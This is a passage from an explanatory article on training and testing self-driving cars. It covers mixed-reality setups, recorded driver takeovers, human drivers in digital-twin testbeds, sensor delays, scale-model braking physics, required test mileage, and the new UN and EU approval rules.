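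These takeovers were all simulated, but *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 real ones, recorded by vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Real drivers often intervene unnecessarily or too late, so a car that copies them exactly will also brake late.

Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the drivers' corrections 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver starts braking 15 metres before a pedestrian, the car has to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the driver starts one second earlier, the car has 25 metres to stop and needs to brake at only 2 metres per second squared.

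A car that starts a turn too soon can hit the kerb, so an earlier correction isn't always better. The researchers therefore added variations of the model's own planned paths and trained a second network to rank all the candidate paths, using ordinary driving as good examples and the paths that had led to a takeover as bad ones. If a candidate scored clearly better than what the car had done in the six seconds before a takeover, the model learned to drive that path instead.

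They tested the updated model in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. It handled 479 without a collision or other failure, compared with 416 before the update. Copying the drivers directly would have raised the number to 442. As in the replays by Gao and colleagues, the other traffic followed its recorded movements, so it could not brake for the car or give way.

The moments before a human takeover are not always useful for training. During a lane change, for example, the vehicle that later causes the danger may still be out of view. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) discards the moments before a takeover if the road user responsible was not yet visible to the car, because training on them might teach the car to brake unnecessarily. It keeps the recovery afterwards.

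### What is physical, and who is at risk

The table describes each method during training. Even a policy that learned without any risk can hit something in its first physical test.

| Method | Physical | Virtual | Can the robot hit something? | Are other people exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reality, Cambridge | Car and track | Traffic and obstacles | Not the traffic | No |
| Simulation alone, drone and arm | Nothing | Everything | No | No |
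| Real bumps, Honda and colleagues | Car and soft walls | Nothing | Yes, often | No |
| Virtual track edges, Hildisch and colleagues | Car, track and outer barriers | Track edges | Only if it crosses the run-off area | No |
| Emergency brake, SAFER | Robot and office | Nothing | Yes, if the brake comes too late | Yes, people in the office |
| Human takeover, Li and colleagues | Vehicle, roads and traffic | Nothing | Yes, if the person reacts too late | Yes |
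| Simulated takeovers, Gao and colleagues | Nothing | Everything | No | No |
| Recorded takeovers, Ren and colleagues | The recorded drives | Alternative paths | Only while recording | Only while recording |

Nobody has compared these methods on the same task, and even the Cambridge study did not include a comparison with more training in simulation alone. The case for mixed reality therefore depends on what each method can and cannot provide.

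The case for mixed reality is strongest for a full-size vehicle near the limit of its grip, such as a car swerving around a pedestrian on a wet road. Tyres are difficult to simulate accurately, and a full-size car can't learn by hitting soft walls. An emergency brake would cut in before the car could practise the swerve, and a person might not react in time to prevent a crash. With a virtual pedestrian, the car can practise on a wet test track, where the main remaining danger is to the safety driver. Mixed reality is also a good final check before a fast drone or car meets physical obstacles, and Sun and colleagues used it this way.

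Simulation is probably enough for a robot arm, and a small, sturdy car can learn by hitting real walls. Mixed reality is a poor choice for tasks that need tens of millions of steps, unless most of the training happens in simulation first. It can't teach skills that depend on physical contact. It also has no particular advantage for learning how people behave in traffic, because virtual road users usually do only what they are programmed to do, while recorded takeovers include the behaviour of actual drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

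## What real traffic contains that virtual traffic leaves out

When two lanes merge, one driver edges forward, the other slows down or closes the gap, and each reacts to what the other seems to intend. The virtual cars in the Cambridge experiment could not do this, because they followed fixed formulas and treated the learning car the same way on its last lap as on its first. If real drivers notice that an automated car always gives way, some will start cutting in front of it, and a policy that has practised only among polite virtual cars has no experience of that. The Michigan group trained its virtual drivers to be dangerous, but that doesn't make them behave like real drivers, who usually cut in because they are in a hurry.

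Better formulas help only up to a point. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that even models built from large collections of recorded driving have difficulty capturing the uncertainty of human behaviour. In their testbed at Tsinghua University, people drive some of the other cars instead.

### Human drivers in the shared scene

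The physical part of the testbed is a 9 by 5 metre road network at 1:14 scale, with model cars 21.5 cm long. Its virtual copy has the dimensions of real roads and adds cars that exist only in software. A server combines the two and sends commands to both kinds of car 50 times a second.

People use simulators with a steering wheel and pedals to drive either a physical or a virtual car. The driver of a physical car can watch the feed from its onboard camera, which doesn't show virtual cars, or the view from its digital twin, which shows every car in the scene.

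For their experiments, Dong and colleagues lined up eight cars:

| Position | Who drives | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (front) | Controller | Physical |
| 2 | Person | Physical |
| 3 | Controller | Virtual |
| 4 | Person | Physical |
| 5 | Person | Virtual |
| 6 | Controller | Virtual |
| 7 | Controller | Virtual |
| 8 | Person | Virtual |

The controller used cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which cars share their speeds by radio. Its rule amounts to this:

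acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (front car's speed − own speed) + k₃ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The second term lets an automated car start slowing down as soon as the front car does, even if the driver directly ahead hasn't reacted yet.

At full-size scale, the line moved at about 10 km/h. In one experiment, the front car briefly changed its speed by about 3 km/h. In the other, it slowed to 1 km/h over nine seconds, crawled for 20 seconds and sped up again. The automated cars smoothed out these changes, while the human drivers amplified them, especially the last driver in the line.

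Three collisions also occurred, even though the four drivers had between five and twenty years' experience, knew what the front car would do and had been told to drive cautiously. Each collision involved at least one virtual car, so nothing was damaged.

Dong and colleagues take the collisions as evidence that this kind of cruise control has limited safety benefits when half the cars have human drivers. That may be true, but the simulators could also have caused the collisions. Drivers in a real queue rarely hit a car that takes nine seconds to slow down from 10 km/h. Distance is harder to judge on a screen, and drivers who know a crash is harmless have less reason to pay attention. The experiment shows that people behave differently from the formulas, but it doesn't show that they drove as they would on a road. Repeating it with formulas in place of the four people, and then with the same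 people in real cars at walking pace, would help show which explanation is right.

The controller did not learn from the collisions. A learning policy could replace it, but people would have to drive throughout its training. A million decisions would take each of the four drivers about 28 hours, which is feasible. The 100 million steps that one racing drone needed in simulation would take each driver about 16 months of full-time work. It makes more sense to train the policy among formula-driven cars first and add human drivers near the end, or to record how people drive in the testbed and use the recordings to improve the virtual drivers.

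Real pedestrians and cyclists can also join a scene. The MIT group did this with a motion-capture suit, and Ohio State with a phone. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a bicycle on a tilting platform. The rider steers, leans, brakes and gives hand signals, and the automated car's camera receives a picture of a virtual cyclist doing the same. Cyclists and drivers communicate through such signals, but a virtual cyclist on a fixed path doesn't signal in response to anything.

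But the signals arrive late. To measure the delay, the researchers filmed the rider and the virtual cyclist together and counted the video frames between the real arm reaching a right angle to the body and the virtual arm doing the same. Over ten trials, the delay differed considerably between raising and lowering the arm. The researchers consider most of their delays acceptable for people interacting with a machine in real time, but the delay acceptable for a car depends on its speed.

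### Virtual objects that arrive late

Suppose a real car drives at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards a virtual pedestrian, and the simulation receives the car's position a tenth of a second late:

position error = speed × delay = 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 metres

The digital twin is then 1.4 metres behind where it should be, so the pedestrian appears 1.4 metres too far away. If the car starts braking at its usual apparent distance, it stops 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian than it would without the delay, which can turn a narrow miss into a virtual collision.

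The table applies the same formula to measured delays. One delay comes from *Seeing What the Vehicle Sees* (2026), which linked a small robot to a virtual-reality scene and ran it around a closed path 20 times. None of these vehicles was travelling at 14 metres per second when researchers measured its delay, so the distances show only what the same delays would mean for a car in a town.

| System | What the delay covers | Average delay | Distance at 14 m/s |
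|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot, *Seeing What the Vehicle Sees* | One message from robot to computer | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Lincoln, Michigan | Communication between car and simulation | 33 ms | 0.5 m |
| Rover, Pisa | Whole exchange, including virtual sensor data | 72 ms | 1.0 m |
| Electric car, Sim-on-Wheels | Inserting virtual objects into the picture | 98 ms | 1.4 m |
| Electric car, Sim-on-Wheels | Everything from picture to command | 455 ms | 6.4 m |

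The lower figures cover fewer steps, so they do not necessarily indicate a better system. The 30 milliseconds for the small robot, for example, leave out the time taken to capture, compress and display the camera picture.

Engineers can correct for a constant delay by moving the twin forward by its speed times the delay. If the car is braking at 7 metres per second squared, this correction is off by only 3.5 cm for a delay of a tenth of a second. A varying delay is harder to correct. The small robot's delay had a standard deviation of 13 milliseconds. A car moving at 14 metres per second travels 18 cm in that time, an error it could tolerate. At that speed, the Pisa rover's occasional delays of more than 200 milliseconds would put a car more than 2.8 metres out of place.

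*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports this kind of problem with a road vehicle. The platform tests cars that share what their sensors detect. When its simulation briefly slows down, messages from the real vehicle arrive at a different point in the simulated events, so two runs with identical settings can turn out differently. In training, the same braking decision might then be penalized in one run but not in the next. A policy can learn despite such noise, but it needs more runs. The developers plan to put all parts of the platform on a common clock.

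The delay in training can also be too short. In Sim-on-Wheels, the car needed about 357 of the 455 milliseconds to process camera images and decide what to do, which it would have to do even without virtual objects. A policy that receives exact positions by radio after 33 milliseconds skips much of this work. At 14 metres per second, a car travels 4.5 metres in the 324 milliseconds between the two. If the policy later has to rely on a camera program that slow, it will brake too late, even though it performed correctly in training. Production cars should process images faster than this research car did, but training still has to include whatever delay remains.

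Position errors cause similar trouble and are easier to overlook. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) measures the distance between a real car and its virtual copy:

error = √((x_real − x_copy)² + (y_real − y_copy)²)

This catches delays and lost messages but, like the Ohio State comparison of paths, it misses errors in the real car's measured position. Finding those errors requires a second, more accurate measurement. The hybrid platform for cooperative perception still uses artificial position noise, but its developers plan to replace it with errors measured on the real vehicle against a precise satellite reference.

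Virtual objects also tend to produce cleaner sensor data than physical ones, even with sensor injection. Physical dummies are better in this respect. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow soft targets and moving platforms in place of real road users, provided that they have the characteristics that matter to the car's sensors. Training with a dummy is slow, though, because somebody has to pick it up after every collision.

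### Why a model car stops too soon

Even if a virtual pedestrian appears in the right place at the right time, a car still has to stop. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect and a the braking rate. At 14 metres per second, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the braking part is 14 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the delay part and quadruples the braking part.

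The braking rate has a limit that hardly depends on the car's size. The largest force that tyres can exert is roughly the friction coefficient times the car's weight. A heavier car has more grip but also more mass to stop, and the two cancel out:

maximum braking rate = friction coefficient × 9.8 m/s²

With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a model car and a full-size one can both brake at about 7 metres per second squared. Real tyres complicate this, but the basic problem remains that the model's braking rate doesn't shrink with its size.

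Researchers usually scale an experiment by dividing all distances and speeds by the same number. A 1:14 model then drives at 1 metre per second to represent a car travelling at 14 metres per second. The model can stop in about 7 cm, which corresponds to 1 metre on a full-size road, but the real car needs 14 metres. A policy that learned on the model to brake at the last safe moment would, in the real car, hit a pedestrian at nearly full speed.

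Driving the model faster corrects the braking distance. The right speed is 14 / √14, or about 3.7 metres per second. But this makes the delay wrong:

| Car | Speed | Braking distance at full-size scale | Distance covered in 0.1 s at full-size scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size car | 14 m/s | 14 m | 1.4 m |
| 1:14 model, speed divided by 14 | 1 m/s | 1 m | 1.4 m |
| 1:14 model, speed divided by √14 | 3.7 m/s | 14 m | 5.2 m |

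No single speed matches both columns. To match them, the researchers would have to run the faster model with delays of about 27 milliseconds instead of 100, or keep the slower one and limit its braking to 0.5 metres per second squared.

Dong and colleagues included virtual cars with adjustable physics partly because miniature cars move differently from full-size ones. Their experiments also involved only gentle braking. A deceleration of 0.28 metres per second squared at full-size scale is only 0.02 on the model, so a full-size car is the sensible choice for testing emergency braking. The physical cars' speeds still fluctuated noticeably more than those of the virtual cars, so even slow model cars add disturbances that the simulation lacked.

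A full-size car still passes through virtual pedestrians without feeling anything. The simulation can at least calculate how bad the impact would have been. Suppose the car starts braking 10 metres before the pedestrian, although it needs 14:

impact speed = √(14² − 2 × 7 × 10) = 7.5 metres per second

The car has lost 71% of its kinetic energy by then, which could mean an injury instead of a death. If the brakes take effect a tenth of a second later, the impact speed is 8.7 metres per second and the remaining energy is about a third higher. A plain count of collisions scores both cases the same as not braking at all. A penalty that grows with the square of the impact speed would reward the policy for braking even when it can't avoid the crash. The simulation would still leave out what happens after the impact, such as the car spinning into the next lane.

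Most of these reward functions also leave out passenger comfort. A policy that makes an emergency stop for every doubtful object may rarely crash in simulation but be very uncomfortable to ride in. It also raises the risk of being hit from behind. The EU rules include a test for this, in which a car's braking demand must not exceed 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Developers can add penalties for hard braking, but then they have to decide how much discomfort to accept for a given reduction in risk.

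### How many miles without a death?

A policy that has stopped colliding with virtual cars may still be unsafe, simply because the worst crashes are so rare. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much driving it takes to find out. If a car has r fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

chance of no fatal crash = e^(−r × n)

If an event occurs at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile.

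In 2024, US roads had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 1.2 fatal crashes if, for simplicity, each death counts as one crash. The Michigan group's figure for ordinary crashes was 1.9 per million miles for an average driver.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of any kind | 1.9 per million miles | 1.6 million |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |

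One car averaging 40 miles per hour day and night would take about 700 years to cover 250 million miles. If one death occurred on the way, the distance needed would rise to about 395 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would get through 250 million miles without a death only one time in twenty, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. A car that fails may therefore still be as safe as human drivers, or safer.

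Virtual miles are much cheaper, and importance weighting can reduce the number needed. But the result applies only to the simulated traffic. Suppose that once in 10 million miles a car meets a situation that nobody programmed into the simulation, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and crashes in half of these cases. If one in four of these crashes kills someone, this situation alone adds 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, about as many as human drivers cause in total. Even a billion virtual miles would not reveal this risk, because the situation would never occur in them.

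Learning adds another difficulty because each update changes the policy, so a strict count has to start again from zero. Engineers can reasonably argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but the seesaw problem that the Michigan group described is a reason not to assume so.

Large fleets can cover the real distances much sooner. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, private robotaxi fleets in China and the US more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles. If each vehicle drives 100 miles a day, together they cover the 250 million miles in about ten months, and the 1.6 million miles for ordinary crashes in two days. But the fleets belong to different companies with different software. A company with 1,000 cars would need nearly seven years to drive 250 million miles, and would have replaced its software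 many times by then. It therefore has to judge much of its safety by frequent, minor crashes and assume that deaths will fall along with them. Deaths may not fall if the software is good at avoiding minor scrapes but bad at noticing motorcyclists.

Recorded driving, such as the takeovers from Chinese cities or Waymo's traffic recordings, can also fill some of the gaps in virtual traffic, because it captures odd behaviour that nobody would think to program. But to make the recorded drivers respond to the car's new decisions, developers have to replace them with models, which again rely on guesses about how people react.

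### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators have begun to set conditions for using such tests as evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules come in two versions, each under a different international agreement. Countries have six months from 30 July to object to the version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026). It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

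The rules set no maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and authorities can ask for more tests if they aren't convinced. This approach is sensible because no manufacturer can drive the hundreds of millions of miles calculated above before selling its first car, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who assess the case.

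Assessors have to consider all three kinds of test together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a passage requiring the combined results to cover enough situations to support the manufacturer's claims. The passages it quotes count real-world tests as evidence, but require manufacturers to show which situations the tests covered. They don't support the further claim by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, that miles driven are not evidence.

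A late amendment would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs lists the amendment as part of the text that went to the vote. For a car in virtual traffic, a complete list of limits would have to include the behaviour of the other drivers.

The United States voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, but the vote doesn't make the rules US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment by the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country then starts its own process and can decline the rules if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley expects that the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles,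 and as of March 2026 the US had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. So a US developer doesn't need a regulator to approve its simulator before selling a car, although it may have to defend the simulator later if something goes wrong.

The EU is stricter. Under its 2022 rules, approval may draw on simulation but may not rest on it alone. The approval authority has to carry out or witness physical tests, in which the car must, where relevant to its intended use:

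- avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h
- stop behind a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more
- cope with vehicles cutting in at different distances and speeds
- handle junctions, roundabouts and traffic signs on real roads

For virtual tests, the manufacturer must show that its tools are credible. It must compare their results with physical measurements, using quantities such as detection rate, position, speed or time to collision. It must also find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. A one-metre difference between stopping for a virtual obstacle and for a physical one, as in Sim-on-Wheels, would therefore not by itself rule out a tool. The manufacturer would have to justify the difference for the specific test, which is easier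 for lane changes than for stopping just short of a pedestrian.

The rules describe vehicle-in-the-loop as a combination of a real vehicle and a virtual environment that can reproduce the vehicle's motion as accurately as the real world does. This description doesn't extend to the accuracy of the virtual traffic. The rules also require that developers be able to reproduce the results of any model with random elements. Developers can replay the same random numbers for the virtual traffic, but a real car never drives exactly the same way twice, and the traffic can vary too because it reacts to the car. Repeating the test and reporting the spread of results would be more informative than reporting a single successful run.

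These credibility requirements apply to virtual tests a manufacturer uses to validate its system. They don't limit which simulator the manufacturer uses to train a policy or how many virtual crashes it includes in the training.

Automated parking may be where mixed reality can contribute most under these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the sale of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The parking cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in their path. A car can reach that speed in about 17 metres at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, and can stop from it in about 5 metres. Even a modest test lot has enough room for this, so a policy could practise over its whole speed range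 among virtual pedestrians before it is tested with the physical objects that approval requires.
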